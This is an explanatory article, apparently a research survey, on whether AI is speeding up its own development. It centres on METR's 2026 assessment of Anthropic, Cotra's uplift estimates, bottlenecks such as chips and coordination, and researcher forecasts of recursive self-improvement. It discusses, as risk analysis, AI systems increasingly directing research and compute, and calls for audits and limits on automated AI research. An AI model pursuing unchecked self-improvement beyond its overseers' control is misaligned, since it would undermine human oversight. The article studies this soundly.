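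In METR's own six runs on the speedrun, experiments accounted for about 70–90% of the cost of most attempts. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful because the agents had constant access to four machines full of chips. The share therefore reflects spending when chips are plentiful and doesn't measure how many chips the agents need. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR estimates that agents were better value than human researchers only up to a budget of about $3,000 at most. It also doubts that cheaper experiments would have led to much larger improvements, so a lack of good ideas seems to have limited these agents more than a lack of chips.

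### Experiments on the bottleneck itself

Data on past spending can't settle the question, because companies expanded their staff, chips and models at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much those researchers improve an algorithm. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ.

A simple trial could give each team one or four AI agents and, independently, 10 or 40 hours on a chip. If four agents with 10 hours do about as well as one agent with 40 hours, labour can replace computing power on that task. If neither increase helps much alone but both together help a lot, the two inputs are complements.

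*TasteVal* (2026) uses part of this design. One agent chooses the experiments and interprets them, while another writes and runs the code. The first agent has 120 hours to get the best possible score but only 40 hours of use of a single chip, so it has to decide which experiments are worth running. Repeating the test with different chip-time budgets would show how far choosing experiments well can make up for having less computing power.

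Such tests on small models would not settle the dispute about frontier scale. Ho and Whitfill also suggest checking whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, but they concede that a check at the frontier would take a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford. AI companies could help without running new experiments by publishing how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI agents, as Cunningham and colleagues ask them to do.

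### Data, time and organisations

A shortage of data may limit an intelligence explosion to some fields rather than stop it. Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Data that models produce and check themselves can make up for this in much of AI research, but less so in fields such as biology, where checks often need laboratory work. The result could be the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

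Long training runs delay an explosion but do not prevent it. They set a minimum generation time, although a lab can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after pre-training. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If three weeks of a twelve-week project consist of steps that have to happen in sequence, adding agents can make the project at most four times as fast.

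Coordination limits how many agents are useful at once. In "Lossy self-improvement", Lambert describes a researcher who gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon, partly because similar models tend to come up with similar solutions.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) agrees that today's agents are too alike, but expects developers to make them more varied. Agents can also share code and notes without years of training, which could make a much larger team useful. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly methods for dividing up research improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, coordination doesn't hold back an explosion. If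 they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology as a whole, the explosion is slower. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising. That last case could still produce several years of progress in one year, but as a single jump, not a weak explosion. To test which case applies, Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time.

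Lambert also mentions company politics, though he doesn't consider it a large source of friction. Research leaders decide who gets the chips, and he doubts that they will let AI systems spend billions of dollars' worth of computing on their own. This would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because leaders could delegate more if AI proved good at choosing experiments.

Tasks that AI can't do may be the most serious of these limits. As a doctoral student, Lambert saw great excitement about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the choice of network designs and settings, but it never changed his job. He argues that a lower error on one test often doesn't make a model more useful, and that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance. If that means 90% of the work, and AI can't help with any of it, even unlimited AI labour would make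 post-training only about 11% faster, which would rule out even a weak explosion there. A weak explosion is still possible if people have to do only the last tenth of the work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

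## The measured acceleration at Anthropic in 2026

The growth models rely mostly on data from years when people did nearly all AI research. In autumn 2026, METR studied Anthropic, a leading lab whose researchers already used AI for much of their work. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI.

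### Eleven weeks of access

METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions and its list of evidence in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, the computing power used in different areas of training, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic staff. The interviews left out some particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld data in a few cases.

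In return for this access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and state where they depended on redacted material. In the report's opening, translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

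Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster. That is a good reason to hide training methods, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed only such details.

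METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and framing, and that the report's argument did not account for the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated.

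### What the scores show

The public part of METR's case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts old and new models on one scale, which a single benchmark can't do for long because early models fail nearly all of its problems and later ones solve nearly all of them.

Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, said Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

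From all the evidence, including the hidden evidence, METR judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Some team members disagreed, but most came to accept the doubling. They had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends so much on adding computing power.

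The result depends partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in the safety report for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR got a higher figure because it included these newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The newest models must therefore lie above the line that fitted the older ones, which may mean that the rate was still rising. But they cover only a few months. Three months would add 2.5 points at a rate of 10 points a year and 5 points at double that rate, and a difference of 2.5 points between a handful of models could easily arise by chance.

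METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that almost every version still showed progress about twice as fast. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did a partial check with public data, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but the check convinced him.

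Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Anthropic built Claude Mythos in this period using a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If that jump accounted for 5 of the 19 points in the example, the other 14 would be ordinary progress, at 1.4 times the old rate. Ord's estimate from the real data is also 1.4 times the old rate.

Ord's objection is compatible with METR's finding that training compute did not start growing faster. A lab's computing power may grow steadily for years while the lab trains a much larger model only occasionally. If one of these larger models arrives just after the date where the analysis splits the data, progress looks faster in the later period even though compute is on its usual trend.

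The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the scores visible. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to the charge that METR relied on one graph, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see.

The speed-up also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals'. If Anthropic was catching up, the acceleration should fade, because a lab can adopt methods that already work elsewhere only until it draws level.

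METR gives other reasons why its estimate may be too high. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal rate for those years was 13 points instead of 10, a gain of 19 would be only a 1.5-fold acceleration. Also, the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it provides little evidence of whether models improved at open-ended work, such as the research projects on which Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed.

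But a benchmark index can also understate progress. Rodriguez cites METR's observation that mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even as models solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. METR adds that some growth rates may have risen further in recent months, and that AI may soon take over more of the research.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with wide uncertainty. On the simplest reading, if progress rose from 10 points a year to 20, then 8 of the 10 extra points come from using AI, and Anthropic would have progressed at 12 points a year without it. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

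Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this number, but part of it was ruling out other explanations. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it but could not account for how long it has lasted.

That last step is open to doubt, because a single breakthrough can have a lasting effect. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up compared with a straight-line trend from 2023, apparently because of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep, though Epoch could not determine the exact rate. If a new way of building models can cause both a jump and faster progress afterwards, something similar could have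 happened at Anthropic in late 2025, although the hidden evidence may rule this out.

Some positive evidence also supports a role for AI. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. In interviews, staff described large gains. One researcher said promising directions had emerged because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see what worked. This resembles AlphaEvolve's search, except that people supply the ideas and Claude does much of the testing.

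In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That is twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Staff may also have been thinking only of the work that AI does best.

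So far, most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw some signs that this may change. Another sign is Anthropic's own automation index, published in September, in which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work Claude "led", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

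If METR is right about the cause, models that can't develop their successors alone can still help people develop them much faster. This supports the claim that much of AI research needs only what current models do well. It doesn't show that the models extrapolate, because known methods are mostly enough for trying out many ideas that people suggest.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had set a threshold for this situation in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress", and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

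- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of that research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic plans to be monitoring its internal AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal by the time it crosses the threshold.

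In its August risk report, Anthropic said that it had not reached this point and that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but few readers would have guessed that the number was so close to 2, and METR's interval is too wide to distinguish the two values. In a companion review published with the main assessment, METR compared the public risk report with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration".

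Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its business in a prospectus, the S-1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan. Anthropic argued in that version that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. In an amended version a few days before METR's report, the company disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

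Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since agreed, stating in its latest filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. The company was still evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks of METR's, along with new safety and security measures.

This admission adds less to METR's evidence than it may seem to, because Anthropic's policy lets it count expected as well as observed progress, and the company was working from much the same data as METR. Investors reading a prospectus may also welcome faster progress, while regulators and the public may ask why the company is going ahead.

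### From a doubled rate to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two.

Cotra first separates software progress from growth in chips. She treats a model's overall capability as depending on *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If both triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of growth into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. If chips contribute a third of ordinary progress instead of half, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast as usual. Cotra considers an algorithmic speedup of 2.5 to 3 times reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 because the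 size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

In the second step, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally for finding better algorithms, and that each can partly replace the other. In the production function for research, this means α is 0.5 and ρ is 0. Output then grows with the square root of labour, so finding improvements two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

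The third step allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A lab that improves its algorithms faster also uses up the easy improvements faster. Suppose research effort normally has to double every year to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. At three times that rate, it has to double every four months, or rise eightfold in a year. If hiring and new chips still supply only one doubling, AI has to supply the remaining fourfold rise. The uplift from AI must therefore keep growing just to hold the new rate. After several months of fast progress, Cotra puts the uplift needed today at roughly 10.

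She stresses that this figure is very uncertain. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher gets as much done in a day as they used to in ten. She distinguishes this from each researcher becoming like a team of ten, which would achieve less than ten times as much as one person.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The table shows what the first two steps imply for METR's range if chips contribute half of ordinary progress and AI labour causes all of the acceleration. The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's guess that only a third of research spending goes to labour.

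| Overall rate of progress | Rate of algorithmic progress | Uplift if labour counts for half | Uplift if labour counts for a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old rate | 1.6 times | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 | 27 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 | 125 |

If labour is a poor substitute for chips, the uplift has to be higher still. With ρ at −1 and a fixed supply of chips, even unlimited labour would only double research output, so more labour alone could never triple the rate of algorithmic progress.

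Cotra notes that her estimate is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. This agreement is not strong confirmation, because the calculation can produce anything from about 3 to more than 100 and METR gives the polls so little weight. The calculation is more useful for understanding how the speedup changes over time. If ideas get harder to find, a tool of fixed quality speeds up progress for a while, then the rate gradually falls back. A year at double the old rate would therefore suggest that each new model helped researchers more than the last, unless some other input was also growing faster.

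Cotra expects the acceleration to continue as better models speed up the researchers further. Her extrapolation, which she calls naive, implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Rodriguez gives a simple example of compounding, in which the first two years of progress take one year, and each further two years of progress take six months, then three months, then six weeks. Eight years of progress would then take less than two years, compared with four years at a steady doubled rate. METR has measured only the first year, which is the same on both paths.

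### The missing computing power

The critics accept that Anthropic is using AI to speed up its research, but dispute what this implies. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball summarises the early reactions of David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. Between them, they objected that the public evidence lacks rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that Anthropic's growth in capabilities seems to come from even faster growth in its spending on computing power.

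METR's finding about training compute answers only part of the second objection. Steady growth in training compute produces steady progress, so it can't explain why progress got faster. But Ball points out that labs also need compute to run their models. Claude needs it for coding, experiment design, data generation and analysis, and every leading lab has greatly expanded this use since METR's baseline period.

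AI still mattered, since running the models of 2024 on the same chips would presumably have achieved much less. But a lab could get ten times as much AI labour as a year ago either from better software, with a new model that does ten times as much work on the same chips, or by paying to run the same model on ten times as many chips. In practice both happen together, and only the gain from better software would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

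METR had access to data on how much Anthropic spends on running agents, so it may know roughly how the gain divides between the two. Without those figures, readers can't treat METR's 80% as the share of the acceleration that a lab would keep on fixed chips.

### Naam's September argument

In September, before METR published its findings, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research was far too weak for an explosion. He agreed that AI was already helping to improve AI and expected progress to be very fast compared with nearly any other technology, but he saw no runaway acceleration in the data. He argued that just maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources and may also require better AI. He estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

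Public data supported him. Epoch AI estimated that the best score on its public index rose by about 15 points a year using data to December 2025, and by about 14 using data to September 2026. Growth had sped up in 2024 but had been steady since. Even Mowshowitz, who thinks an explosion may be close, grants that, from released models alone, one can argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and the trend was otherwise unchanged.

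METR's data weaken this part of Naam's argument because they show that a steady public trend can coexist with faster progress inside a lab. But the data come from only one company. If the best models across the industry kept improving at the old rate while Anthropic's improved twice as fast, Anthropic may have been catching up, as METR suggests.

The data also bear on the strength of the feedback, which must reach 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' model before progress accelerates by itself. If people and new chips add 10 points a year and the strength is 0.5, feedback adds 5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, for a total of 20 points a year. Half of the progress then comes from feedback. In general, once the rate of progress has settled, this share equals the strength of the feedback.

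If Naam's figure refers to the same threshold, he had in mind a strength of 0.1 to 0.2, so feedback would account for 10–20% of progress. METR's central estimates imply a strength of 0.4, because if progress has doubled and AI contributed 80% of the increase, AI accounts for 40% of the total. The strength is about 0.2 with METR's low estimate of a 1.3-fold speedup and about 0.5 with its high estimate of a 3-fold speedup.

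This calculation is rough, and it counts all of AI's contribution as feedback, including the part that came from buying more chips to run agents. It suggests that Naam probably underestimated the feedback by a factor of two or more. It doesn't suggest that his conclusion was wrong, because at 0.4 the feedback would still have to become two and a half times stronger before progress could accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues had used a different method to estimate the feedback at about 0.6, which is also below the threshold of 1.

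His point about resources also holds. Anthropic doubled its rate of progress while it kept adding chips and staff, and METR's findings don't show what would have happened if it had stopped adding them.

### A faster rate and a rising rate

METR measured a faster rate, but an explosion needs a rate that keeps rising without extra chips or researchers. The calculation above assumes that Anthropic's rate has settled at its new level. If the feedback is already above 1, or is quickly getting stronger, the rate could still be rising from double its old level to triple. One year of data, which METR summarises with a single steeper line, can't show whether the rate has settled or is still rising.

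METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, it isn't confident in the result, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding also concerns a company that can keep buying chips. A lab may avoid a compute shortage for years by spending more and still run into one as soon as the supply stops growing.

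More informative data would break the rate down into periods of a few months and show how much staff, experiments and spending on agents grew in each. If the rate kept rising while these inputs grew no faster than before, the feedback would be getting stronger. Finding out whether progress could sustain itself would also require an estimate of how much it depends on growth in these inputs, perhaps by giving some teams access to each new model but a fixed budget of chips for several months.

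Anthropic's plans may make the answer harder to find. In November, on the first day its shares traded, chief executive Dario Amodei compared the faster progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and can now go 200. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), he suggested driving at perhaps 90 and using the rest of the gain to build the models in the right way. If Anthropic does this, its benchmark scores may stop accelerating even as the feedback grows stronger, and a later measurement would have to distinguish deliberate restraint from a limit on what the company could do.

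## What researchers and forecasters expect

METR's report covers one company over about a year, so people can still disagree widely about what comes next. Some forecasters expect AI to outdo the best human AI researchers in 2027. Others have argued that even *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as skilled people, probably won't arrive this decade.

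### The September 2026 paper

Chan and colleagues published their paper on a possible intelligence explosion in September 2026, about five weeks before METR's report. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, up from a few seconds in 2023. One automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can be less strict than the main conference. They write that the productivity gains from AI are still too small to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They expect AI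 to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

They also mention a tentative date, mid-2028, for AI that can do months-long research projects. The date is based on METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024, and it depends heavily on the starting point. On METR's tests, the best model of early 2026 completed 4-hour tasks 80% of the time, according to Naam. Nine doublings in 27 months would turn 4 hours into about 2,000, or a year of full-time work. But Naam estimates that on real research tasks, OpenAI's agents reach 80% only when the tasks are about 16 minutes long. If that figure doubles every three months from October 2026, it reaches about 27 hours by mid-2028, less than a working week.

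To estimate how fast progress could become after full automation, Chan and colleagues put λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 into the growth equation. These are averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI. With these values, each software doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

This calculation ignores limits on computing power and data. It also uses a λ above 1, although duplicated work usually keeps λ at or below 1. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 2.7 years.

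The paper gives no probability of an intelligence explosion. Its authors consider one far from certain, as Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Two of them, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, produced some of the earlier estimates that favour an explosion, so the evidence isn't fully independent of the paper.

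### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers, and in August and September 2025 they interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

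Most described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and later develops AI on its own. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Many therefore accepted that recursive self-improvement was possible but questioned whether it would lead to explosive growth.

They disagreed about whether incremental improvements would be enough. Company researchers mostly thought so, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. The groups' views overlapped, though. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and described it as an enormous search over training settings.

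A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the field, because nobody can identify such ideas in advance. Fifteen interviewees separated having ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be the harder part. Interviewees named computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

Company researchers said they were confident because they had repeatedly seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong in their work. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said a researcher who talks about an intelligence explosion may look like a crackpot. The difference may also be partly due to people who expect rapid progress having more reason to join AI companies.

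Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. We can't infer from this what most AI researchers think, because the sample was small and not random. Ten participants came through professional contacts and recommendations, partly from an AI safety training programme that also funded the study.

The interviews also predate nearly all the evidence from 2026. The PhD student who doubted that models could change the field still expected AI to find much better pre-training methods within a year or two. About a year later, OpenAI's researchers gave Codex part of the credit for the ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

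### METR's pilot study

Also in August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study of what evidence would change forecasters' minds. They surveyed 8 experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record in general forecasting competitions.

The main question was whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that some two-year period would bring as large a relative increase in effective compute as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. Assuming that AI did better than people at open-ended, month-long research projects, they gave medians of 20.5% and 18%.

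METR concludes that seeing how AI does on such projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. But even if AI beat people at month-long research, both groups saw only about a one-in-five chance that progress would speed up threefold.

The deadline explains some of this caution, because the two-year period has to start by January 2027. If 2027 brings as much progress as two years did at the old rate, 2028 has to bring as much as four years did.

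A stronger assumption, that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, had more effect on the experts. They then considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. METR treats the results as suggestive because there were only 18 participants, whose answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

### The forecasts side by side

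Many of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. This 2025 scenario describes how automated AI research leads to superintelligence during 2027. The group's forecasts use three milestones:

- An *automated coder* is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
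- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave new forecasts for the other two milestones on 10 November, five days after METR's report.

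In late 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI would probably not arrive this decade.

OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, whose extrapolation of Anthropic's automation data has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027.

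| Source | Made in | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR pilot study | 2025 | Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | – |
| Marcus | Late 2025 | AGI | Probably not this decade | – |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues (Kokotajlo's earlier forecast) | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 | – |
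| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI does months-long research projects | Mid-2028 | Time-horizon trend continues |
| OpenAI | 2026 | AI researcher | March 2028 | A company goal |
| Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 | Automation trend continues |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
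| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

We can't compare these numbers directly because they refer to different events. Companies might have an automated coder for years while people still choose the experiments, and an AI that excels at AI research might still be bad at a lawyer's job. A forecaster could expect automated AI research in 2028 and AGI decades later without contradiction, but only by assuming low returns to research or severe bottlenecks. Otherwise the automated researchers would probably develop AGI much sooner.

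The November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If AI companies do slow down, as Dario Amodei has proposed, events in 2027 may not show whether those forecasts were right. The table omits Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year and the 49% in Tadepalli's simulations because both are calculated results that neither author offers as a forecast.

### The November revision

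Lifland and colleagues based their revision mainly on METR's report. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate with AI and would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without it, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the group's model. The group calculates that the acceleration is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

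They then projected the trend in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Projecting from Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and projecting from the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. When the forecasters keep only the runs of their model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median is February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

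These methods support each other less than they seem to, because several of them rely on recent data from Anthropic. The result is also sensitive to METR's wide range. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of about 1.2, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026. A forecaster who thought a 1.7-fold speed-up very unlikely has reason to doubt the measurement as well as the model.

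METR's next publication, on 20 November, did not point to a slowdown. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Capability or bottlenecks

Much of the dispute about 2027 and 2028 concerns what models can do in real research. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, benchmarks suggest AI can handle tasks 33 times longer than those OpenAI's agents manage inside the company, and 41 times longer than those at Google. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the gap between METR's tests and companies' internal tasks at only two- or threefold. The two estimates may differ partly because they require different levels of reliability, as the Redwood article mostly discusses tasks that AI completes half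 the time.

If task lengths double every three months, a two- to threefold gap delays a forecast by three to five months, and a 33-fold gap delays it by about 15. Naam expects a longer delay because he finds the real-world figure is growing much more slowly than the benchmark.

METR's report moved part of the debate from capability to returns and bottlenecks. Lifland and colleagues revised their dates mainly because AI seemed to be speeding up progress more than they had expected, not because it had passed a new test of ability. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. If they are right, progress could slow as soon as spending growth slows, even if the models are very capable.

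Both disagreements were already visible in METR's pilot study. When the two groups assumed that AI could do month-long research, their forecasts came close together, but most of the doubt about a threefold acceleration remained. Doubts about returns and bottlenecks are therefore common even among people who agree about what models can do.

### Who gains from the answer

AI companies benefit if investors believe that AGI is close. Marcus called material such as *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic. But the company scientists who signed the September paper ask governments to consider mandatory reporting, outside audits and ways to limit automated AI research, measures that could be costly for their employers.

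The AI Futures forecasters want an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, and forecasting early dates makes their case more urgent. Sceptics also have published positions to defend, and the academics' remarks about looking like a crackpot suggest that doubt can be safer for a career. These interests are a reason to check how accurate earlier forecasts were.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

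In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors began writing. Kokotajlo later pushed his dates back, and in late 2025 Marcus declared the scenario postponed. The group then brought its dates forward again. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. Less than three months later, METR's findings surprised them.

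A large swing in the group's scoring of *AI 2027* suggests that the group had poor information early on about uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research. The newsletter Second Thoughts noted that the group had put overall progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but uplift at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. By November, the group estimated that uplift was ahead of the scenario.

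Naam, meanwhile, estimates that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can handle by more than a hundredfold. Both findings could be right if AI speeds up research well before it can do long projects alone. The Redwood forecaster has moved toward this view and now thinks AI is more useful at a given level of ability than he had assumed. He had also expected AI to handle programming tasks about 4 times as long as METR's if the results were cheap and easy to check, but now thinks they can be around 20 times as long.

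Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but a researcher argued in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that this was unlikely.
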